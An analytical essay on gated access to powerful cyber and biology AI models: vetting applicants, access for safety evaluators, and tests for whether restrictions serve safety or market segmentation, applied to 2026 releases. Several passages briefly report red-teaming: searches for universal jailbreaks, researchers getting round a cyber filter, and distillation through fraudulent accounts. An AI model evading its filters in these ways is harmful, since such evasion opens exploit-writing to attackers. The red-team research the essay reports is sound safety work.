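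Letting applicants reapply without limit has the same weakness as repeating the check. If each attempt gave a malicious applicant an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a forged document that failed once may fail again, but an applicant can also learn from each refusal. The developer should keep earlier applications on file and require new evidence with each attempt. Anthropic recommends reapplying when something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence, but does not require either.

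Suppose a developer made the check stricter, so that it rejected 95% of malicious applicants but also 15% of legitimate ones. It would keep out five more malicious applicants and refuse 990 more legitimate ones, or 198 for each additional malicious applicant stopped. This might be worthwhile for a tool that can attack power grids, but probably not for one that analyses malware.

Tiers let the developer use the strict check only where it is worthwhile. Suppose that 9,000 of the legitimate applicants need only defensive tools, and that a lighter check wrongly refuses 1% of them. The strict check wrongly refuses 15% of the other 900. The developer then makes 90 + 135 = 225 wrong refusals instead of 495. If all 100 malicious applicants try for the advanced tier, five get in instead of ten.

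The other 95 could then apply for the defensive tier. If the lighter check stopped half of them, about 48 would get in, so tiers lower the risk only if the defensive tools are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic's test is encouraging because Defense Access unlocked so little, but it still allowed four successes, compared with none for a user without approval.

### Measuring the errors

A developer can roughly estimate how many of its refusals were wrong by having a second team review a random sample of 100. The same method works badly for admissions. In the illustrative case, only about one admitted user in 940 is malicious, so a sample of 100 would usually contain none. The developer has to find malicious users by monitoring what users do after they are admitted.

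The public statistics should cover applications, approvals, refusals and decision times, broken down by tier, country, size of organisation and whether the applicant was already a customer. They should also cover appeals, reversals, exceptions and withdrawals. If a group is so small that its figures could identify an applicant, the developer can combine it with another.

Lavinda also recommends reporting how many recipients use their access, how soon they start and whether they are still using it after, say, 90 days. As a researcher at an American university, she won access for a team of 25. University policy required staff to ask the IT service before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked, and after 18 days had received only an automated ticket. One case can't show how common such delays are, but the AI company could have counted all 25 places as a success while she waited.

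Figures on results are useful too, but they can't replace figures on admission. Help Net Security reports that Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. This suggests that giving them access helped a lot, but it doesn't show what organisations outside the programme could have found.

### What can stay secret, and the problem of gaming

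The developer should publish every condition that an honest applicant has to meet. It can keep a detail secret if publishing it would help an unqualified applicant appear to qualify. This covers how the developer recognises forged documents, which patterns link an account to known attackers, how much unusual activity triggers a review, and what it asks in interviews. It may also have to protect information that a government or another company supplied about an applicant.

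A written refusal should follow the same division. The developer can write, "We could not confirm that your company employs two certified testers," so that an honest applicant knows what to fix. It doesn't need to add that it became suspicious because both certificates had the same typo.

Impostors can study published criteria, but whether this matters depends on the criterion. An applicant who buys a security key and turns off password sign-in only to qualify still has a safer account. If the developer confirms a professional accreditation with the body that issued it, knowing about the requirement in advance helps an impostor very little.

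Other conditions are easier to exploit. If a business must be at least a year old, an attacker could buy a dormant company and put up a website describing its services. This is a real drawback of publishing the criteria. The developer can limit it by combining weak evidence with something harder to fake, such as a call to a past client whose contact details the developer finds independently.

Keeping the access criteria secret offers only limited protection against a patient attacker, who can submit several applications and compare the results. It also favors applicants who can ask an account manager what the reviewers want. Publishing the criteria and hiding the detection methods seems clearly better than hiding both.

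### Discretion and favouritism

Published conditions cannot cover every case, so the people who decide will need some discretion, which they could use to favour friends and large customers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in the policies that 12 AI companies had published on catastrophic risks. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to predict what a company would do or to establish later whether it had kept its word. Measured against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median company scored 18% and the best 34%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

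Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies wrote, not how they behaved, and did not look at admission rules. But anyone who wants to check the decisions of a developer that admits users at its "sole discretion" faces the same difficulty.

Developers should keep some discretion, because removing it would mostly hurt unusual applicants, who are the least likely to have the standard documents. But each exception should be visible. Two people, at least one from outside sales, should approve it and record which condition they waived and why the risk was still acceptable. The developer should publish how many exceptions it made and what share went to existing customers. It should also keep a log of changes to the criteria, with reasons, so that it can't quietly loosen a rule for one applicant and tighten it again afterwards.

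### An unaffiliated researcher in a small country

Anthropic and OpenAI would currently consider a researcher who works alone and has no certificates only for their defensive tiers, even if the researcher wanted to write an exploit to prove a possible flaw in a medical device. Access is more restricted in biology, where OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* is open only to organisations.

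Under the template, the researcher could prove their identity with a passport and their skill with published flaws they were credited for finding. To show they have permission to test the device, they could provide proof that they own it and a copy of the manufacturer's rules for reporting flaws. The developer should approve defensive tools immediately, but allow exploit writing only for this device and for a limited period, such as 60 days.

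That leaves the problem of a home computer with unknown security. For biological data used to train AI, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a "trusted research environment", where approved users bring their code to the protected data and only checked results can leave. A developer could similarly give the researcher a closed remote workspace with the model and a copy of the device's software, and check the exploit before sending it to the manufacturer. This would take a lot of staff time, so the developer could probably do it only for a limited number of projects.

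The researcher also needs to know in advance whether their country is eligible. *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), by the Pakistani group Digital Rights Foundation, criticised the lack of equitable access when OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to selected users. Sanctions may require a developer to exclude some countries. But if the only obstacle is that the developer's verification company does not recognise a country's identity cards, a local partner could check them instead.

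For dangerous biology work, the developer would have a stronger reason to require that an institution be involved, because someone has to oversee the laboratory. But the developer could accept a host laboratory that takes responsibility for the project, even if it does not employ the researcher.

### A hospital with weak security

A hospital has a strong claim to receive help, because an attack on it can endanger patients. But suppose its staff share passwords and nobody checks who logs in. If the developer gave the hospital an advanced hacking tool, an intruder who stole a login could use the tool against the hospital or others.

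The developer should refuse direct access to the advanced model and offer an alternative. An approved security firm could operate the model and give the hospital a reviewed report, as Anthropic's rules for managed services allow. The hospital could also keep using ordinary models, which Anthropic considers suitable for reviewing code, fixing known problems and sorting security alerts.

The report also needs protection, because a list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to an attacker and the hospital's email may already be compromised. The firm should deliver the report through a separate secure channel and help repair the most serious flaws first. It should also keep patients' records out of prompts, since the developer may store those prompts.

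The written refusal should list the missing controls, such as individual accounts and a second proof of identity, so that the hospital can apply again once it has them. But a hospital that can't afford secure logins may not be able to afford a security firm either, and no admission rule will solve that without a subsidy.

### A rival AI developer

A rival developer may have a good reason to apply for access, since it has to protect its own model weights from theft. It may also want to distil the restricted model or learn how its safeguards work. The developer deciding on the application has an incentive to exaggerate these risks, because refusing access holds back a competitor.

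Being a competitor should therefore not disqualify an applicant. The developer should ask a competitor for the same proofs and controls as any other company, and add limits that address distillation. These could include a ban on training models with the outputs, a cap on volume, and approval only for a named security team that does not build models. A distiller generally needs many outputs, while a security team usually needs fewer, more specialised ones, so a cap may separate them reasonably well. If the developer still refuses access, it should explain why these limits would not be enough.

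Data retention is also a problem for the rival, because its security team's prompts could contain unpublished code and details of that code's weaknesses, and the developer, a competitor, would hold the records. The rival could instead store the records itself while automated checks look for misuse, or an outside firm could hold them. An outsider should also make the final decision on the application, because everyone at the developer has a conflict of interest.

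### An independent safety evaluator

Independent evaluators test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether its safeguards work. Rules written for customers don't suit this work, because they usually limit users to systems they have permission to attack and keep on some safeguards that can hide what the model can do. Evaluators need to attack the model itself, sometimes with the safeguards off, and to start before release.

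Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide an evaluator's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it fits | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
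| Model | Prompts, answers and reasoning; versions without refusals; filters on or off | Also further training, the probabilities behind each answer, and the filters' responses | Also full access to the model's internal workings and its filters |
| Information | System prompt, safeguards and their performance, outline of internal tests | Also test methods and operating settings | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data |
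| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to give evaluators "appropriate" access, and the levels are an interpretation of that term. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

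Giving evaluators more time can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. Deeper access can partly make up for a shorter evaluation, since an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind an answer needs fewer samples. But it can't fully replace time, because more complicated methods also take longer to use.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers could provide AL2 today. This is plausible, as they found earlier examples of several elements of AL2, such as further training on an evaluator's own data. AL3 is more speculative, because no outside evaluator had tried full internal access on a closed model when they wrote. They worked only from public information, and other readers of the Code could define the levels differently.

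The deeper the access, the more damage a careless or dishonest evaluator could do. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts in a project that Google supported. They list seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
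- stolen logins
- access that continues after the work is over

Hurel and colleagues assign each countermeasure to the developer, the evaluator or both. This usefully adds to item 4, because the evaluator can protect its own computers but only the developer can make an account expire on the agreed day. Developers can also let evaluators study a model's internal workings through a controlled connection, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers.

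For item 3, an evaluator could show published evaluations, secure facilities and a list of its funders and clients. The list matters because an evaluator that works for several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. Under item 6, the developer should keep the evaluator's test questions away from the staff who train the model, because they could prepare the model for the test. Access should also be free, so that the developer cannot use the price to keep out a critic.

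A developer that chooses its own evaluators has an obvious reason to prefer lenient ones. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends fast-track appeals for researchers and says policymakers should set up an access programme with an independent mediator. The mediator could choose among the qualified evaluators, and the developer could still object on specific security grounds.

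The terms should also specify who controls publication. In 2020, Apple offered security researchers iPhones that were easier to examine, on condition that Apple would decide when they could discuss any flaw they reported. According to ZDNet's *Google's Project Zero team won't be applying for Apple's SRD program* (2020), several leading iPhone researchers decided not to apply, including Google's Project Zero, which uses a 90-day disclosure policy. An AI developer could avoid this by agreeing on a fixed publication date before the tests begin. It could ask the evaluator to remove instructions that would help an attacker, but should have no power to delay or change the conclusions.

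## How to tell a safety restriction from market segmentation

A developer can publish its access criteria in full and still design them mainly to earn more. Readers can recognise this more easily if they know how sellers divide their customers when a product costs almost nothing to copy.

Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for reasons other than cost. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, explains why it suits information. The first copy is expensive to produce and further copies are cheap, so sellers base prices on what buyers are willing to pay rather than on production cost. If a seller can see which group a buyer belongs to, it can set a price for each group, as with student discounts. Otherwise, it can use versioning, which means offering different versions at different prices and letting buyers choose.

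*Versioning* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) lists many features a seller can vary, including speed, technical support and freedom to make copies. Delay is one of the oldest, as when publishers sell the hardback first to readers who can't wait and the paperback later to everyone else.

Some sellers even pay to make a worse version of their product. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) studies products that manufacturers deliberately damage to price discriminate. In one example, IBM sold a cheaper printer that was identical to its standard model except for a chip that slowed it from ten pages a minute to five. Wolfram Research had to write extra code so that the student version of its mathematics program, Mathematica, would run without the part of the computer that speeds up calculations.

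### A worked example

Suppose a developer can sell a model to 200 firms and 1,000 small buyers, and serving them costs nothing. The figures are illustrative and show the most that each buyer would pay:

| | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 200 firms | 100 | 40 |
| Each of 1,000 small buyers | 20 | 15 |

If the developer sells one version at one price, it can earn at most 24,000, by selling the full version to everyone at 20. At 100, only the firms would buy the full version, which would bring in 20,000. The reduced version alone would earn at most 18,000.

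The developer can earn more by selling the full version at 75 and the reduced one at 15:

200 × 75 + 1,000 × 15 = 30,000

The firms still choose the full version because the cheaper one is no better a deal for them. A firm that pays 75 for the full version, which it values at 100, gains 25. It would also gain 25 by paying 15 for the reduced version, which it values at 40. Shapiro and Varian note that the full version has to offer the same gain or slightly more, so in practice the developer would charge just under 75 to make firms prefer it. If the developer charged 100, the firms would all switch to the reduced version, and revenue would fall to 18,000.

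The price of the full version therefore depends on how badly the reduced version serves the firms. Suppose the developer removes another feature that only firms use, so that they value the reduced version at 30 while small buyers still value it at 15. The developer can then charge firms 85 and earn 32,000. It could justify paying up to 2,000 for the engineering work, although no buyer benefits from it. Varian recounts that the French economist Dupuit saw the same logic in nineteenth-century railways, where companies left third-class carriages without roofs to discourage passengers who could afford second class from travelling third.

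*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) shows that selling a reduced version alongside the full one is profitable only if the reduced version keeps a smaller share of the full version's value for the highest-paying buyers than for the others. In the example, it keeps 40% for firms and 75% for small buyers. If it kept 75% for both, the developer could charge only 40 for the full version, and selling two versions would earn 23,000, less than the developer would earn at the best single price.

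Versioning can help or harm buyers. With 200 firms, it harms them, because each firm gains 25 instead of the 80 it gained at the single price of 20, and the small buyers get a worse product. With 300 firms, the best single price would be 100, and the small buyers would not buy. Selling two versions would then give them a product, leave each firm 25 better off and raise the seller's revenue from 30,000 to 37,500. Deneckere and McAfee point out that damaging a product can benefit some people in this way without making anyone worse off.

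An access programme also lets the developer identify its buyers, which ordinary versioning does not. In the original example, the developer would earn 40,000 if it could charge each group a separate price for the full version. An application form that covers an organisation's size, industry and planned work could therefore be as useful to the sales team as to the safety team. A developer can rule out this use by keeping the forms away from the staff who set prices.

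### Motive, effect and justification

A restriction's motive is the developer's reason for adopting it, and its effect is what it does to users, rivals and the public. A restriction is justified if it prevents more harm than it causes and no milder measure would work as well.

A restriction can be justified even if it is profitable. If a developer allows only vetted testers to use its model to write exploits, and charges them a high price, it may earn more and also prevent attacks. A developer that is sincerely worried about attacks can still design a restriction badly, for example by refusing applicants from most countries even though attackers there can download an equally capable model.

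*Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, suggests that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons and that its policies also happen to suit its business. If so, the company's sincerity would not settle whether its rules are sound. The newsletter compares Anthropic to Apple, which has presented self-serving decisions as good for users and has often been right.

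A restriction can also cause unintended harm, which counts against it whatever its motive. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that limiting access concentrates control over AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that a decision no African government could change left African organisations out of the Mythos Preview programme.

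Someone writing admission rules should care most about whether a restriction is justified. The developer's motive still matters because outsiders often have to rely on the developer's own account of the danger, and because a developer that profits from a restriction may keep it too long.

### Six tests

An observation helps identify a developer's motive only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose an outsider initially thinks safety and revenue are equally likely to be the main motive. If 80% of safety-minded developers and 60% of revenue-minded ones would give free credits to defenders, seeing a developer do so raises the probability of a safety motive only from 50% to 57%. If 60% of safety-minded developers but only 10% of revenue-minded ones would refuse a rich applicant with poor security, seeing a refusal raises it from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented,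 and many developers will have both motives, but they show why some evidence deserves much more weight.

Trade law has dealt with a similar problem, because a government can present protection for local firms as a health rule. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, reproduced in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, allows exceptions for aims such as health. But a government may not use them to discriminate unjustifiably between countries "where the same conditions prevail", or as "a disguised restriction on international trade". Sutrisno, who examines a dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, writes that to count as necessary, a measure must have a legitimate aim, contribute to that aim, and have no less restrictive alternative reasonably available.

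These rules bind governments, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy. They supply the principle behind several of the tests below, but which observations would point to a safety restriction and which to market segmentation is inferred.

| Test | Suggests safety | Suggests segmentation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each condition lower a named risk? | Misuse would be easier without it | It measures spending, such as a minimum contract | AI access proposal; trade law |
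| Does the developer admit safe applicants who pay little and refuse rich unsafe ones? | Similar applicants get the same answer whatever they spend | Large customers get in with weaker controls | Trade law, adapted |
| Does the restriction cover only the dangerous capability? | Harmless work stays open to everyone | Approval also brings unrelated benefits, such as speed | Trade law, adapted |
| Do rivals face the same rules? | Rivals with equal controls get equal access | A rule excludes rivals but not others who pose the same risk | Trade law, adapted |
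| Is there an end condition? | A fall in risk ends the restriction | A sales goal ends it, or nothing does | Inference |
| Does the developer bear costs that a pure profit motive would avoid? | It gives up income it is unlikely to recover | Its costs support a higher price | Inference |

### Conditions and applicants

An outsider can apply the test about named risks by imagining each condition removed in turn. If a rule on secure logins were removed, a thief could more easily take over an approved account. Removing a minimum contract of, say, $100,000 would not obviously make any attack easier, since a well-funded attacker could pay anyway. Toh and Jain would base access to the most capable systems on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, none of which depends on how much an applicant pays.

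The developer should also have evidence that a condition works. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission examined why manufacturers make products hard to repair, for example by gluing parts in place or withholding diagnostic software. Manufacturers had cited safety among their reasons, but the agency found "scant evidence" for their justifications. A safety reason for restricting a model can also be plausible without having been tested.

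A developer may have a safety reason for requiring payment. A paid account may help it trace a user, and a more expensive plan may include better controls over who logs in. An outsider can test this explanation by asking whether the developer accepts another way of achieving the same thing, such as a free account with a verified identity. If the developer refuses every alternative, the safety explanation becomes much weaker.

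The ideal evidence for the test about rich and poor applicants would be two applications that differ only in budget. Outsiders seldom have such pairs, but an auditor with access to the files could look for close matches. Approval rates alone can mislead. Suppose 100 existing customers and 100 newcomers apply, and 80 of the customers but only 30 of the newcomers have the required security controls. If reviewers approve 90% of applicants with the controls and 10% of those without, they approve 74 customers and 34 newcomers. The gap looks like favouritism, even though the reviewers treated both groups the same way.

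There may also be an innocent reason why a safe applicant who pays little has to wait. Checking a small organisation can take as much staff time as checking a large one, and the large one may protect more people. This justifies putting some applicants earlier in the queue, but not refusing the others.

A developer that refuses a wealthy but unsafe applicant loses a sale, so the refusal is stronger evidence of a safety motive. The evidence is weaker if the applicant is also a competitor. Developers seldom publicise such refusals, so this evidence will usually have to come from an auditor.

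### Scope

McAfee describes the seller's ideal reduced version as one that keeps the basic functions but has none of the services high-paying customers want. A safety restriction should instead remove what attackers want. An outsider can therefore ask whether attackers or high-paying customers lose more from the missing feature.

Restrictions on computer security work often take the same capability away from attackers and well-funded testing teams, so the other benefits of approval are better evidence of why the restriction exists. If approved users also get faster answers or better support on ordinary work, the danger of exploits does not explain those benefits.

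Knowing that two versions share one underlying model does little to show whether a restriction is for safety or market segmentation. Sharp, an electronics maker, sold a cheaper DVD player that could play European discs, but it hid the necessary button under the plastic cover of the remote control. Customers got the feature back by cutting a hole in the cover. Hiding the button protected no one. A developer that puts filters around a shared model is also hiding an ability the product already has, but the filters may stop an attack.

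A restriction may also be too broad without a commercial motive. The developer may not know how to separate the dangerous skill from ordinary programming, or it may want a wide safety margin at first, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. These explanations are more convincing if the developer narrows the restriction as its filters improve, and less so if harmless work stays blocked while a more expensive version allows it.

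### Rivals

A rule can be worded neutrally and still affect only competitors. The fairest test is to compare how the developer treats a competitor with how it treats an applicant that poses the same risk but sells nothing similar. For example, a university laboratory that wants to collect millions of a model's answers to train its own model could spread the dangerous capability just as a competitor could. A developer that refuses the competitor for this reason should refuse the laboratory too, unless the laboratory has better controls.

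The risk of distillation can still justify treating rivals more strictly. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes Anthropic's claim that three AI laboratories made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the claim is accurate, the risk is real, but those users concealed who they were, so a rule excluding rivals who apply openly would not have stopped them.

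A developer's stated reason should also match the rule. If the developer fears that rivals with weak safeguards will build dangerous models, as Anthropic said when it limited Fable 5's help with such work, it should be willing to consider giving access to a rival with strong safeguards. Refusing every rival would suggest a commercial motive, or at least a rule broader than the stated reason requires.

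### End conditions

An end condition is limited evidence of a safety motive, because commercial restrictions can also be temporary. A publisher, for example, may sell only hardbacks at first and release a paperback later. The event that triggers the change is better evidence of the motive.

Developers have an obvious safety reason to lift a restriction when equivalent tools become available. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, developers expected equivalents of Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. But competition also removes the commercial reason for a restriction. Shapiro and Varian describe how the price of telephone directories on compact disc fell from hundreds of dollars to a few dollars once competitors sold the same listings. A developer that opens access when equivalents appear could therefore be responding to lower risk, lower prices or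 both.

Safety and commercial motives are easier to tell apart when risk and revenue change at different times. For example, a free tool might match a restricted model's ability to write exploits, while customers still pay extra for the restricted model because it is more convenient. A developer concerned only with safety would then have little reason to keep the restriction, but one concerned only with revenue would keep it.

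A restriction may lack an end condition only because the developer cannot predict when the risk will fall, although the developer could still set a review date. The timing of a wider release can also mislead. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic attributed the release to greater confidence in its safeguards, and the date is consistent with both that explanation and a commercial motive.

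### Costs

The costs that help reveal a developer's motive are those it cannot recover through higher prices. Spending money on a restriction does not by itself show that the developer cares about safety, since IBM also paid for a chip that made its printer worse. In the worked example, a developer that withholds the model from small buyers altogether can sell only to the firms, at 100 each, and earns 20,000. It could have earned 10,000 more by selling two versions, and giving that up would be fairly good evidence of a motive other than market segmentation.

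Poor sales of a restricted version are less convincing evidence of a safety motive, because a seller can profit from offering an expensive version that few people buy. Varian describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between microwave ovens priced at $109.99 and $179.99. When the researchers added a similar oven at $199.99, the share choosing the $179.99 oven rose from 43% to 60%, because that oven now looked like a compromise.

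A developer may accept a loss now to improve its reputation or avoid regulation later, so a commercial decision can look like a sacrifice. It is also a mistake to distrust a safety measure just because the developer loses no money by adopting it. If a simple filter stops most attacks and annoys few customers, a safety-minded developer should choose it, as a profit-minded one would.

### Scarce computing capacity

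The worked example assumes that serving another customer costs nothing, but a developer may not have enough chips for everyone who wants a powerful model. Such a shortage is a third reason to restrict access, separate from safety and segmentation. Stratechery argues that computing power used for one customer is unavailable to another, and that Anthropic was already short of it when it announced Mythos Preview. The newsletter also supported using the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

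Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that some sceptics suspected capacity was the real reason for the limited release, while Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. Outsiders could not tell which was true from the list of users. If the developer in the example can serve only 200 customers, its most profitable choice is to sell the full version to the firms at 100 each. Outsiders then see large firms with access and small buyers without it, as they might under a safety restriction. The developer also gives up nothing by excluding the small buyers, because it could not have served them.

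The form of the restriction is more informative. A capacity limit should restrict how much people use a model, whether their requests are harmless or dangerous, and should loosen when new hardware arrives. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* reports that when Anthropic rented a data centre with over 220,000 chips, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for several plans and stopped lowering limits at peak times for Pro and Max users. New chips would not justify loosening a safety restriction, because they don't make an attacker less dangerous.

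Scarcity can also explain a high price. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Mythos might be priced at five times as much as Opus 4 because of the cost of running it on the available hardware, plausibly with some extra profit. By this outsider's estimate, that cost will fall to perhaps twice that of Opus 4 by the end of 2026. If it does and the price stays the same, scarcity will no longer explain most of the difference in price.

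A shortage of computing capacity justifies a limit on the number of users but doesn't determine who they should be. A developer with 200 places could sell them to the highest bidders, reserve them for hospitals and open-source maintainers, or hold a lottery among qualified applicants. The developer should therefore publish its capacity limit separately from its safety conditions, explain how it fills the places, and raise the limit when it adds hardware.

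## The tests applied to releases of 2026

Project Glasswing is hard to classify because safety, revenue and a shortage of chips could each have led Anthropic to choose much the same users. The motives behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's cyber models are somewhat easier to judge because both companies offered a restricted version alongside a public one.

### Project Glasswing

Critics have suggested at least four reasons other than safety why Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April. The software entrepreneur David Crawshaw, in comments reported by TechCrunch, argued that restricting a model wins enterprise contracts and makes the model harder to distil. *Release tension* adds that Anthropic could take on new customers only as its computing capacity allowed. It also argues that withholding the best models shifts power to their developers from the makers of apps such as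 Cursor, a coding tool that lets businesses switch between developers' models.

The original price fits the explanation about contracts. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model. If about 50 organisations shared the free credits of up to $100 million equally, each would receive up to $2 million, enough for a large company to come to rely on the model before paying anything. Anthropic values the credits at its list price, so they cost it less than $100 million to provide. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic also promises $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, which it is less likely to recover through sales.

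In June, however, Anthropic offered members Mythos 5, which it described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, for 60% less. This weakens the case that Anthropic restricted access in order to charge more, because a seller that had used free credits to lock customers in would probably have held its price unless it feared losing them to a rival. The cut does not rule out a commercial motive, since OpenAI had begun offering a competing restricted model a month earlier.

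Keeping Mythos Preview from the public protected it from distillation. Anthropic did give access to Google, which develops competing models, but this is only weak evidence against the distillation explanation, because Google was a known user that Anthropic could hold to a contract. The explanation that Anthropic wanted power over app makers is less convincing. Anthropic made Fable 5, a model of the same class, available through its API on the day of its release in June, so any power it gained over companies like Cursor lasted about two months.

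Computing capacity is the most plausible of the four. *Release tension* points out that Anthropic had recently limited how much customers could use Claude at certain times of day, and infers from Mythos's high price that it needed far more computing power than Opus. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied that capacity was the reason. His denial is weak evidence, since he would have had a reason to make it even if it were false.

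Anthropic's conduct in June is better evidence. It openly limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 because it lacked capacity. It planned to include the model in subscriptions until 22 June, then charge separately for it, and return it to subscriptions once there was enough capacity. It restricted Mythos 5 according to who the user was. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a request presumably needs about the same computing power on both. A shortage therefore cannot explain why Anthropic vetted the users of Mythos 5 but not those of Fable 5.

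This does not settle what happened in April, when the model was more expensive and Anthropic may have had fewer chips. A chip shortage could have limited the number of members even if Anthropic had decided to restrict the model for safety. Giving away up to $100 million of use would have been an odd response to a shortage, although the cap limited the total.

Sceptics also point to how soon the wider release came. Stratechery sympathises with those who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing, because the company called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public and then released a version of it two months later. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* took the same suspicion seriously enough to consult outside security experts, and disclosed that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

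Fable 5 did not offer the public the hacking ability that Anthropic had withheld. In Anthropic's tests, Fable's filters stopped all progress on hacking tasks, though the testers did not try to evade them. Outside researchers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic had said in April that it would release Mythos-level capabilities once its safeguards were strong enough, and it narrowed the restriction when it believed they were. Competition could also explain the timing, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had by then matched the first version of Mythos Preview on the institute's simulated company network.

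The head start seems to have helped defenders less than the number of flaws they found suggests. By October, Glasswing members and Anthropic had found about 135,000 flaws, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, or roughly one for every 14 flaws. One patch can repair several flaws, and the figures for members come from only 33 organisations, so the true share repaired may be quite different. Still, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

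Safety was probably the main reason for restricting Mythos Preview. The restriction was probably also justified, because the model could write exploits that freely available models could not, and Anthropic said its filters were not yet good enough to block that work alone. It is unclear whether a shortage of chips would have led to an equally small release anyway. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much spare capacity it had in April and how many qualified applicants it turned away.

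### The prices of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In ordinary versioning, the full version costs more than the reduced one. Anthropic instead charged the same for Mythos 5, which only approved users could get, as for Fable 5. The last column of the table shows the cost of an illustrative job with 10 million tokens of input and 2 million of output:

| Model | Who could use it | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Sample job |
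|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Approved users | $25 | $125 | $500 |
| Mythos 5 | Approved users | $10 | $50 | $200 |
| Fable 5 | Everyone | $10 | $50 | $200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Everyone | $5 | $25 | $100 |

The Opus prices follow from Axios' report that Fable 5 costs twice as much.

The equal price is fairly strong evidence against market segmentation. Many security firms would probably pay extra for a model that writes exploits, but Anthropic did not charge them more. The cyber filter may also reduce Anthropic's sales, because a security team without approval that buys Fable 5 gets Opus 4.8's answers to most of its security questions, which it could get from Opus 4.8 directly for half the price.

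Anthropic could still benefit if vetted teams use more tokens in total, or if the large organisations it meets through the programme buy its other products. But it did not charge more for the full version, which is how the developer in the earlier worked example made its extra money.

### Which filters protect whom

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with limits in four areas:

| Area | Harm to the public | Benefit to Anthropic | Access for vetted users in the June plans |
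|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on software and networks | Reputation, legal protection | Yes, through Mythos 5 |
| Biology and chemistry | Help with weapons | Reputation, legal protection | Yes, for selected researchers |
| Distillation | Copies of the model without safeguards | Fewer cheap competitors | None announced |
| Frontier AI development | Faster progress by developers with weaker safeguards | Less help for competitors | None announced |

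The cyber and biology filters mainly protect the public. Anthropic planned exceptions for people with a legitimate need, which is consistent with a concern about misuse. The biology filter is broad partly for commercial reasons. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The broad filter allowed an earlier launch, but it sent most of biologists' questions to Opus 4.8.

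Anthropic has also made sacrifices to keep the cyber filter working. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. After researchers at Amazon found a way round the filter, Anthropic trained a new one that blocks their method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which annoys ordinary customers. The new filter is weaker evidence of a safety motive than it would otherwise be, because the US government had restricted the model over the Amazon researchers' report and Anthropic needed the restriction lifted.

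The distillation filter protects both the public and the company. Anthropic says it has seen large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to copy Claude's abilities, and that such copies could spread without safeguards. If Mythos Preview's hacking ability comes from general skill with code, as Anthropic believes, a distiller could gain some of that ability by copying ordinary programming work, even if every request for an exploit were blocked. The filter also has a commercial purpose. Stratechery describes how developers spend billions on leading models, and open models then copy them and drive down their value.

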